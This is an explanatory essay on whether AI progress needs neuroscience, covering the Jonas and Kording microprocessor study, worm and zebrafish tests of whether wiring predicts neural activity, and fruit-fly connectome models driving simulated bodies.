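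AI may now influence neuroscience more than neuroscience influences AI. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) argues that neuroscientists should check whether brains use the principles that work in generative AI, and lists attention and scaling laws among the things they could learn from.

Past borrowing is also weak evidence of what the next billion dollars of brain research would bring to AI. *The brain as a blueprint* recommends some newer findings, including circuits of inhibitory neurons and behavioural timescale plasticity. One of these might prove very useful, but so far they are suggestions for experiments. The survey also concedes that ordinary computers are poorly suited to some brain-like methods, especially those that learn from spikes.

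### Current systems

As far as is publicly known, no leading AI model has been trained on brain recordings. Yet the best of them can do things that seemed out of reach until recently.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, because the Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. The gap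 between the two scores came from software around the model and required no new theory of the brain. It's also hard to think of any neuroscience finding from those six months that could explain the jump from 0.5%.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

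AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Neuroscience might help supply the missing ability, but this failure doesn't show that it is necessary.

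### A neuroscientist's view of a microchip

Even people who expect the brain to hold useful lessons for AI may doubt that more data will reveal them. The neuroscientist David Marr compared explaining perception by studying neurons to explaining flight by studying only feathers (Pocket, *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*). *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this worry by applying neuroscience's standard methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, to see whether the methods would reveal how it works.

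Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. That team used the map to write a simulator that tracks every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treating each game as a behaviour and counting a "spike" whenever a transistor switched on.

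| Method | Finding in the chip | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several distinct types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped every game | Says little about what a transistor does |
| Compare activity with the picture on screen | Some transistors seemed tuned to a pixel's brightness | The ones shown had no direct role in setting it |
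| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like a brain's | By-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past predicts another's future | Registers (small stores of data) affect the accumulator, where results collect | True, but in *Pitfall* the method missed the effect in the other direction |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Some matched the clock and the read–write signal | True, but no explanation of how the chip computes |

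In the removal experiment, 385 transistors stopped some games but not others when removed, and some of them stopped only one. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Sorting transistors by their wiring, a method Jonas and Kording took from *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), picked out groups that a chip designer would recognise, including the transistors that hold data. But none of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next, which is what an engineering student learns. Jonas and Kording had perfect data on every part of the chip, so they conclude that more data alone won't explain the brain.

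Unlike typical neurons, a chip's transistors are all alike and behave predictably, and each has far fewer inputs. Jonas and Kording think most of these differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. They also admit that they observed the chip only while games were starting up, and that a task using a single operation, such as repeated addition, would have been more informative.

Engineers had used the chip's wiring map to duplicate it, and the copy ran the games, so it is strange that Communications of the ACM reported the study as a sign that we are far from duplicating the brain in electronics. The engineers succeeded because they already knew exactly what a transistor does, and nobody yet knows exactly what a neuron does. The study is therefore stronger evidence against extracting the brain's algorithms from data than against copying a brain without understanding it. Koene makes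 a similar argument for copying. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines*, he compares working out the brain's high-level processes from observation to reverse engineering a processor by watching it run five hand-picked programs.

A person can have a perfect simulation of a chip and still not understand it. One possible explanation comes from *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which defines reverse engineering as producing a summary that is both faithful and economical. The simulation is faithful but not economical, because it is as complicated as the chip.

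### Replies to the chip study

Some neuroscientists think better experiments would have revealed more. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that Jonas and Kording removed transistors but never stimulated them. Someone who could set the voltage on one transistor would soon learn how it works. They could then study a handful of transistors and discover logic gates, then a circuit that adds. With the wiring map as well, they might recover the whole design. But Benster says nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules this neatly.

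Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, blame the practice of damaging one part at a time. Suppose a machine scores 100 points if either of two parts works. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so a researcher would conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this mistake by averaging how much each part improves the score across every possible order of adding the parts. Here, whichever part comes first adds 100 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of 50.

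Researchers tried both single cuts and Shapley values on a small network that played *Space Invaders* poorly. Removing one particular neuron had little effect, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. The Shapley values ranked the same neuron as the most important in the network and traced its importance to that connection. This is an improvement over single cuts, but there are too many combinations of neurons to test them all. Even a worm's 302 neurons allow about 10⁹¹, so researchers could test only a tiny sample. Ranking neurons by importance also doesn't explain what they compute.

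Byrnes instead proposes starting with what a circuit is for. Jonas and Kording partly agree, as they think a researcher who already understood binary numbers might be able to find the chip's adding circuit by looking for it. For most of the cortex, though, nobody knows as precisely what to look for.

A reply that suits the sceptics better is that builders don't need this kind of understanding. Jonas and Kording note that complex artificial networks are opaque too. Developers trained those networks anyway. The same argument also supports people who want to learn a simulator from brain recordings.

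### Capable and human-like

The brain camps' best answer is that a capable machine may still be quite unlike a person. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford more or less predicted this and saw nothing wrong with it. They expected a machine assembled from AI techniques to be superhuman at some things and "curiously inept" at others, just as an aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't scoop a fish from the sea.

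*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) grants that today's large models have human-like language and reasoning, but says they can't ground their concepts by acting in the world and don't learn what their actions lead to. It proposes adding actions, a hierarchy of reusable parts, and episodic memory (memory for particular events), all modelled on the mammalian brain. The criticism about actions is still fair for robots, but it is already outdated, at least for software. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to act and work out what its actions did, even if it doesn't retain what it learned.

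Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, also considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026). He favours systems that learn to predict abstract descriptions of what will happen next, and *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* cites his design as similar to its own. But someone can agree with him about language models without wanting to scan or record brains. If his design works, engineers may need no more from neuroscience than they took in the 1980s.

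Whether capable AI needs the brain is a separate question from whether human-like AI does. The evidence favours the view that capable AI does not. Systems built without brain data already do a great deal of intellectual work, and more engineering could fix their remaining failures, though nobody has shown that it will. An idea from neuroscience might fix them faster, but that would not make it necessary.

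Whether AI needs brain data to be human-like depends on what "human-like" means. Centaur got a long way toward behaving like a person in familiar situations without training on brain data. But it probably doesn't think the way people do, and to build an AI that does, researchers would need to know something about how human minds work. Brain data is an obvious source of that knowledge, along with psychology experiments.

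Hayes and Ford would ask why anyone wants a human-like machine when there are already plenty of humans. A doctor who wants to test treatments on a model of a depressed brain has a good reason, and so does someone who hopes to survive as an emulation. A company that only wants its engineering done has no obvious need for a human-like machine, but it and everyone else would have a reason to want one if human-like AI also turned out to be safer.

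## Whether wiring predicts activity: the worm and the zebrafish

People who want to copy a brain are betting that a good enough map of its wiring will help predict what its neurons do. Researchers can test this only in animals small enough for them to measure both the wiring and the activity. The worm *C. elegans* and the larval zebrafish are suitable because they are transparent, so researchers can use a microscope to film neurons throughout the living animal's brain.

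The worm is the oldest test case. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, having traced the connections by hand in electron microscope images. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons takes very little computing power, yet forty years later nobody has built an emulation of it that the field accepts.

### What the worm's map leaves out

Like other connectomes, the worm's often doesn't show a synapse's strength or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). The genes a neuron uses give some clues, and researchers already have an atlas of these for each of the worm's neurons, according to *TWISP*, a paper on a worm strain bred for studying how signals travel. But the clues can be misleading. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with the chemical glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also sends a neuropeptide signal.

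Neurons can also communicate without a synapse, by releasing neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid until they reach a cell with the right receptor. Electron microscope images do not show this kind of connection.

Recordings could fill these gaps, but they are incomplete too. Researchers who record the worm's "whole brain" usually film its head, which contains 188 of the 302 neurons. They then have to match each glowing spot to a named neuron on the map, and some neurons are too dim or too crowded to identify in every recording. One recording therefore covers only about half of the worm's neurons.

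### Stimulating the worm's neurons one by one

In the most direct test of the worm's wiring so far, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The worms' neurons contained a light-sensitive protein system for switching them on, a calcium indicator that glowed when they were active, and coloured markers for telling them apart.

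Every 30 seconds, the researchers aimed a laser at a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while filming the rest of the head. They did this in 113 immobilised but awake worms for up to 40 minutes each, or at most about 9,000 stimulations in total. Because almost every neuron in one worm has a counterpart in the others, they could combine the results into a single atlas.

The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough to count as functionally connected to the first. Many of the other pairs were inconclusive, meeting neither the strict test for having a connection nor the one for lacking it. A functional connection can run through several other neurons, and the shortest wired route between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

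To compare these results with what the wiring as a whole would predict, Randi and colleagues built a connectome-constrained model and stimulated its neurons in the same way. They set the strengths of the model's connections from synapse counts and the signs from gene expression.

The wiring had some predictive value. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected, and pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But the model's predictions of response size were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response (its R² was below zero).

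Wrong guesses about signs and strengths explain only part of this failure. When the researchers fitted the signs and strengths to their own measurements, without adding any connections to the wiring diagram, the match improved but was still poor.

They then tested 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms, as expected if some signals travel outside synapses. One neuron, RID, has few and weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it in ordinary worms activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. The shortest wired routes to them depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent.

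Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through signals outside synapses, about as quickly as other pairs do. These pairs make up 4% of the functional connections, which is probably an undercount because the search would miss pairs that also have a wired route. Such signals therefore explain some of the mismatch, but there is no good evidence that they explain most of it.

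The model relied on assumptions about timing and about how neurons combine their inputs, and Randi and colleagues accept that wrong assumptions would have made the match worse. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse consistently failed to respond, and that mismatch doesn't depend on any model. Those synapses might work only when the worm is in a particular state, such as hunger. The same pair often responded to one stimulation but not the next, and sometimes the response changed from excitation to inhibition.

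A simulation based on the atlas's measured responses was best at predicting spontaneous activity, meaning which neurons become active together without stimulation. The connectome-constrained model did less well, and synapse counts alone did badly. This comparison slightly favours the atlas, since both it and the recordings of spontaneous activity came from calcium imaging of immobilised worms. The atlas worms were also unusually sluggish after treatment with the drug that switched on their light-sensitive proteins, crawling at 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

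The problem may also be less severe in larger brains than in the worm's. Chemicals can drift across a worm's head quickly because it is small. Mammals use neuropeptides too, but Randi and colleagues suggest that the size of mammalian brains might limit how fast and how far these signals act.

### Worm models that move

Some modellers have started without all these measurements. OpenWorm, an open-source project that volunteers started in 2011, set out to build a complete digital worm. Its contributors have written software to simulate the neurons, muscles and body, but they haven't combined these into a simulated worm that behaves like a living one.

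A Chinese team got further in 2024 with BAAIWorm. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of models that join brains to bodies, lists it among the most notable recent work. BAAIWorm simulates 136 neurons, each divided into many compartments, and connects them to a soft body with muscles in a virtual fluid. The team took the neurons' shapes and wiring from experiments and adjusted the model until its activity resembled recordings of real worms. The virtual worm's movements change what it senses, so its brain, body and surroundings form a closed loop. It swims towards a source of attractive chemicals along a zigzag path, much as real worms do.

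BAAIWorm is a real achievement, but it falls well short of emulating a worm. It includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and one behaviour is a weak test of a model with so many adjustable values.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a more limited model of a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. Its developers stimulated the model neurons one at a time and produced a map that they could compare with the same part of the atlas. Without stimulation, the model's forward neurons settled at higher levels of activity than its reversal neurons, and other researchers have also found that the worm's network favours forward movement. Checking a model against responses to stimulation is much more demanding than checking whether it can crawl, because the model has to get many separate effects right.

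### A virtual world for a paralysed fish

The larval zebrafish has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, and recording them is hard while the fish swims around. A light-sheet microscope illuminates one thin layer of the brain at a time and builds a three-dimensional image from the layers. If the fish moves, the layers no longer line up. To study brain activity during behaviour, researchers hold the fish still and let it "swim" through a virtual world.

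Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, explain how this works. The researchers paralyse a six-day-old fish with a toxin that stops its nerves from moving its muscles. They fix it to a small platform in a gel and attach two glass tubes to its tail by gentle suction. When the fish tries to swim, its brain still sends signals down the motor nerves, and electrodes in the tubes pick them up. A projector shows moving stripes beneath the fish, and a computer changes their speed according to the strength of the signals:

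speed of the stripes = drift − gain × swimming strength

A zebrafish that sees the ground slide forwards swims to keep up, as if a current were carrying it backwards. In the experiment, moving stripes stood in for the ground, and the gain set how much a given strength of swimming slowed them. If the stripes drift forwards at 10 units and the gain is 1, the fish has to swim with a strength of 10 to hold them still. If the gain is 2, a strength of 5 is enough. The researchers switched between a low gain and one twice as high every 30 seconds, and the fish adjusted how hard it tried to swim.

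In another part of the experiment, the stripes drifted for 15 minutes whatever the fish did. The researchers included this part because zebrafish tend to give up when swimming has no effect. A recording without feedback would therefore show a different behaviour.

Lueckmann and colleagues tested only responses to sights, and a paralysed fish can't feel its tail bend or water flow past. Some laboratories also use virtual worlds with *Danionella*, a tiny relative of the zebrafish that stays transparent as an adult. Hamilton (2026), in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish*, describes experiments in which these fish meet virtual companions while researchers film their brains. The Janelia research campus near Washington, D.C., plans to expand its *Danionella* research from about 10 scientists to 100 or more. It eventually aims to record the fish while they swim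 freely, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026).

Slow scanning is another problem. Lueckmann and colleagues needed 0.9 seconds to scan the brain once, and some zebrafish neurons can fire about a hundred times in that period. Infobae's *Por primera vez, científicos del MIT logran mapear un cerebro completo* (August 2026) reported that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had scanned a whole zebrafish brain 200 times a second. The team used proteins that glow in response to voltage, so it could follow single spikes across the brain. Recordings like these would test a model of spiking neurons much more strictly than calcium imaging can.

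### Forecasting what the fish's neurons will do

Lueckmann and colleagues turned their two-hour recording into a public forecasting contest called ZAPBench. The recording covers 71,721 neurons in one fish, though a few cells at the bottom of the brain were too deep to film. Each model predicts the next half-minute of every neuron's activity from either about four seconds or about four minutes of earlier activity. Its score is the average difference between predicted and recorded cell brightness.

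The researchers compared the models with two simple forecasts. The first is that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The second is that it will match the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

| Forecast | Information it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent average | Each neuron's own past | Most trained models beat it |
| Average response to the stimulus | Earlier repeats of the same scene | Hard to beat half a minute ahead when models see only four seconds |
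| Time-Mix | Each neuron's own past | Close to the best when given four minutes |
| TSMixer | The past of all neurons together | No clear advantage over Time-Mix |
| U-Net | The three-dimensional video of the brain | Best overall when given four seconds, especially for the next frame |

The trained models usually beat the baselines, but by a modest margin. Given four seconds of activity, only 53 of 120 model runs predicted activity half a minute ahead better than the average response to the stimulus did. The researchers also held out of training one kind of scene, in which the left and right sides of the view turned light or dark. The U-Net predicted the next frame for this scene better than the other models did, but it had no such advantage further ahead.

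The most interesting result is that Time-Mix did so well even though it forecasts each neuron without using data from the others. A good forecasting score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how neurons interact. Slow calcium signals make it easier to forecast each neuron separately, because a cell that is bright now will probably still be fairly bright a second later.

Lueckmann and colleagues can't say how much of the error comes from noise that no model could predict, so nobody knows how much better the forecasts could get. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a part of the fish's brain that probably helps with learning and memory. If that pattern holds up, the models are worst in one of the regions that matter most to people who want to copy intelligence.

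### The missing test of the fish's wiring

The ZAPBench models had no access to the fish's wiring, so their scores don't show whether a connectome would have helped. Researchers can eventually test this on the same fish, because they sliced and imaged its brain after recording its activity. The resulting project, Fish Fire&Wire, combines both kinds of data.

Google Research's *Open datasets* calls this map the first complete connectome of a vertebrate and dates its draft version to 2026. "Complete" refers to how much of the brain the map covers. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a map of about 140,000 neurons that still needs proofreading, the correction of errors made by the tracing software. A team is spending about 35 person-years on this work. On 3 September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) still called the combined dataset preliminary and the fully proofread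 map "upcoming".

The researchers also have to match each glowing cell in the recording to a cell in the slices. In 2025, Lueckmann and colleagues had good matches for about 45,000 cells. In *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain*, Chen (2026) reported being able to examine both activity and wiring for a majority of the fish's neurons.

Outside researchers can request early copies of the data, but they must agree not to submit papers or preprints that use it before 1 December 2027. So it may be some time before anyone outside the project publishes a test of whether this fish's wiring improves forecasts of its activity. Connectomes have helped models of the fly's visual system, which gives some reason to hope that wiring will help here too.

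Like the worm's, this map may not show which connections excite and which inhibit. To address this problem, researchers behind Fish1, a separate dataset from Harvard University, labelled some of the neurons in another larval fish before slicing it. The dataset marks 26,915 cells as carrying a gene typical of excitatory neurons and 14,510 as carrying one typical of inhibitory neurons. But Fish1 covers structure, not activity, so researchers would have to apply its labels to the fish whose activity they recorded. Lueckmann and colleagues warn that wiring differs between individual zebrafish, so this transfer would introduce some errors.

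Other researchers build fish models that include a body. Wang-Chen and Ramdya list simZFish, a simulated zebrafish for studying how vision guides swimming, and a model of escape swimming in water of different viscosities. These models can test ideas about particular circuits, but they aren't copies of a whole fish brain.

### Why recordings leave the parameters open

Even with perfect recordings, a modeller may be unable to tell which of many possible models is right. Suppose a light shines on an animal with two neurons, A and B. The activity of A always equals the brightness of the light. B may receive input from A, from the light, or from both:

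B = w · A + c · light

Here w is the strength of the connection from A to B, and c is the strength of the light's direct effect on B. In the recordings, B is always twice as active as A, which fits any values of w and c that add up to 2.

| w | c | B when the light is 10 | B when the light is 15 | B when the light is 10 but an experimenter raises A to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
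| 1 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| −1 | 3 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

All four models match the recordings perfectly. In one, A has no effect on B, and in another, A inhibits B even though the two always rise together. More recording won't distinguish the models if A keeps following the light. Raising A while the light stays the same shows which model is right, because each predicts a different result. This is why Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons instead of only recording them.

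A connectome helps in a different way, by letting the modeller set w to zero if there is no synapse from A to B and A doesn't reach B through neuropeptides. If there is a synapse, w could still be any other value in the table.

The problem gets worse in a real brain. Each neuron in the ZAPBench fish could receive input from any of 71,720 others, but the recording has only 7,879 frames. Even a simple model that adds up weighted inputs would have nine unknown weights for every measurement of a neuron, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the recording exactly. Fish1 has 30 million synapses, or roughly 160 per cell. If a connectome cut each neuron's possible inputs to about that number, the frames would outnumber the unknown weights by nearly 50 to 1. The real advantage would be smaller because calcium changes so slowly that neighbouring frames are nearly the same, but having fewer unknown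 weights is still the best reason to expect wiring to improve models of the fish.

Researchers would still want to stimulate the fish's neurons, but there are so many that this would be hard. At the worm laboratory's rate of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating all 71,721 neurons once would take 25 days without a break. Light damage limited the ZAPBench recording to about two hours, so stimulating every neuron would take about 300 fish. Unlike most worm neurons, zebrafish neurons don't have exact counterparts in other individuals, so combining results across fish would be much less reliable.

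Stimulating neurons one at a time, like removing them one at a time, misses effects that depend on combinations. Wang-Chen and Ramdya say that to test ideas about whole networks, experimenters would need to control precise patterns across many neurons, which they mostly can't do yet. Current methods affect either a few chosen cells or whole regions and cell types. The worm is the most realistic animal in which to get a full set of such measurements, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have proposed using light to work out how each of its neurons turns inputs into outputs.

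## Fly brains in virtual bodies: what the wiring does and what training adds

Modellers have got further with the adult fruit fly than with the worm or the zebrafish. They have complete wiring maps, decades of experiments on what particular neurons do, and genetic tools for switching on specific neurons in living flies, so they can simulate the wiring and check whether the right neurons fire. Several groups have also connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. In videos, the results look much like a real fly, but it is often hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from software that engineers wrote or trained around it.

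### Maps of the brain and the nerve cord

FlyWire, the first map of a whole adult fly brain, came out in 2024 and comes from a single female. Proofreading it took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). But FlyWire stops at the neck. The neurons that move the legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a model built from FlyWire alone has no leg motor neurons.

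Two newer maps each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) comes from a female, and *Nature* published it in June 2026. MaleCNS, which Janelia made with some help from Google, comes from a male, and *Cell* published it in September 2026.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, counts 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synapses in MaleCNS, a map of a male fly, and 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses in BANC, a map of a female. Male flies are unlikely to have three times as many synapses as females, so most of the difference in synapse counts probably comes from how each project's software detects synapses and which ones the researchers keep. Counts from the same map can also differ. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, get 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses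 from BANC, partly because they include some cells labelled as non-neuronal in the map.

These counts matter because most fly models, like the worm model, use them to set connection strengths. Muñoz Arias had to make each synapse about a third weaker in MaleCNS than in BANC to stop activity from spreading too widely.

### A whole brain with one adjustable constant

Most of the later work builds on a brain model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made from FlyWire. It has 127,400 neurons, and every one is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a threshold and time constants from earlier fly research. The strength of each connection is

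strength = sign × number of synapses × W

Software predicts the sign (positive for excitation, negative for inhibition) from the electron microscope images. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the only constant the researchers adjusted.

In this kind of model, a neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts (mV) above rest. If W is 0.275 mV, the value Muñoz Arias uses for BANC, one spike arriving through 100 synapses raises the voltage by only about 4 mV at its peak, because the input fades within a few milliseconds and the membrane responds slowly. Two such spikes must arrive together to make the neuron fire.

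No neuron in the model fires until someone activates part of the network. Shiu and colleagues began with the neurons that taste sugar, making them fire 10 to 200 times a second. This made MN9 fire, as it does in real flies. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The lowest rate activated 45 neurons, and the highest activated 455.

Next they checked whether this depended on the fly's actual wiring. With sugar neurons firing 100 times a second, the real network activated MN9 in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, only 1 of 100 networks activated it.

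They also compared the model with ten types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that switching on eight of them would activate MN9. It was less accurate at predicting which types are necessary. Earlier experiments had found that five were, but only three of those five reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% when each was silenced in the model.

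### Where the "95 percent" comes from

Articles about the fly brain often say that this model predicts behaviour with 95% accuracy. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, which reproduces an Eon Systems announcement, says it "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026) says the model predicted the behaviour of "the simulated fly" with the same accuracy.

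The figure probably comes from an experiment on real flies. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and recorded whether the flies extended the proboscis. They then compared the results with the model's predictions for MN9 when each type fired 50 times a second.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
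| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%, though the paper reports only "greater than 90%". Most types have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The more impressive result is that 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, when picking 11 types at random would find one or two. It still missed 4 of the 14 types that do have an effect. The experiment didn't involve a simulated fly, and it tested only whether one movement occurred.

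Some of the model's failures have plausible explanations. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it inhibits other neurons, which has no effect in a model where every neuron is silent to begin with. The researchers suspected that another type, Usnea, works by releasing neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene in Usnea that neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Signalling outside synapses also caused trouble in modelling the worm.

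The model also predicted that Ir94e neurons, a poorly understood class of taste neurons, would discourage feeding but wouldn't stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed this. The model worked on a separate circuit too, identifying neurons that make flies groom their antennae. So wiring and very simple simulated neurons are enough to predict a good deal about these two short, inborn responses.

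### Keeping the wiring and training the rest

Shiu and colleagues assumed that all neurons are alike. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead kept the wiring fixed and used training to find the properties that a connectome leaves out.

Their model covers 64 types of cell in the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same small circuit for each point in its view, so the researchers gave all neurons of one type the same properties. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

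The researchers set these numbers by training the model on video clips to work out which way each part of the picture was moving, not by fitting them to recordings of neurons. A small extra network, the decoder, turned the model neurons' activity into an answer. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the fly circuit had to compare earlier images with later ones.

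The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming. They also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the neurons that respond to movement in particular directions.

In the controls, a version with the right wiring but random values for the unknowns still correctly predicted whether cells prefer bright or dark, but it predicted poorly which directions of movement they prefer. Trained versions given only which types of cell connect to which, without the detailed wiring, also made poor predictions. The detailed wiring was therefore enough to predict the preference for bright or dark, but predicting the preferred direction also required training.

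This method works without recordings, which would be a big advantage in larger brains. But the researchers have to know what the circuit is for, and fly motion detection is among the best-understood computations in neuroscience. The 50 versions also ended up with different values for the unknowns, the same ambiguity that affects models fitted to recordings.

### Simulated bodies

Most embodied fly models use one of two bodies. NeuroMechFly has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Flybody can fly as well as walk. Both run in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. At each step, often a tenth of a millisecond or less, MuJoCo uses the torque at every joint, gravity and contact with the ground to calculate how the body moves and what its simulated senses detect next.

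Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that many of these body models still use rigid parts, lack detailed muscles and sense organs, and require modellers to guess how strongly each joint responds to a command.

A simulated fly also needs a way to turn the firing of neurons into movement, and nobody has measured that conversion for the whole fly. Some modellers train a network to do it, while others write rules by hand or connect each motor neuron to a joint. The choice matters because a good enough converter can make the fly walk well whatever the brain model does. The best check is to replace the connectome with a shuffled one, or with one from another animal, change nothing else, and see whether the fly performs as well.

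### Controllers that learn to use the connectome

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (February 2026) describe FlyGM, a controller that gets most of its behaviour from training. It uses the fly's connections but has little else in common with a fly's brain.

A trained network compresses the body's sensory readings into a short list of numbers and sends the same list to every sensory neuron, so neurons from the eye and the mouth receive identical input. Each model neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. These numbers pass along the fixed connections, weighted by synapse counts. A second trained network then updates each neuron using a learned description of that neuron. A third turns the activity of the output neurons into joint movements.

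FlyGM first learned to copy flybody's existing controllers, which are ordinary neural networks without a connectome. It then improved by trial and error. On the sharpest turns in the test, its direction was off by 8.3 degrees. The error was 13.6 degrees for a rewired network in which each neuron kept its number of connections, 13.9 for an ordinary neural network, and 125 for a completely random network.

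This suggests that a fly's wiring is a good structure for learning to control a fly's body, which might interest engineers, but the result is weak evidence that FlyGM works like a fly. Jin and colleagues treat the chemical glutamate as excitatory, whereas the untrained fly models described below treat it as inhibitory. If those models are right, many of FlyGM's connections have the wrong sign, yet it still beat the rewired network. The advantage also may not be general. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which the apparent benefits of connectome wiring in trained networks mostly disappeared when they were compared with networks rewired in this way.

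The release of MaleCNS in September 2026 prompted a wave of more playful projects. People posted videos of the fly connectome playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demos he could check didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demo said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it wasn't using the picture much. Other projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by training. Mineault concluded that in such projects "the connectome is beside the point", though he liked seeing the public play with real scientific data.

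### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton, who thinks bodies may be necessary for intelligence, made the same criticism with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington used the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to control flybody.

The researchers sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in a random mixture, without matching touch to touch or smell to smell. They left the worm's wiring untrained. Then they trained a network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the joint movements of real flies.

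The simulated fly walked very realistically. The worm's wiring can't have contained the instructions for walking, because worms don't have legs and a fly's legs have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. The trained network had learned those instructions. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, but they don't report testing this.

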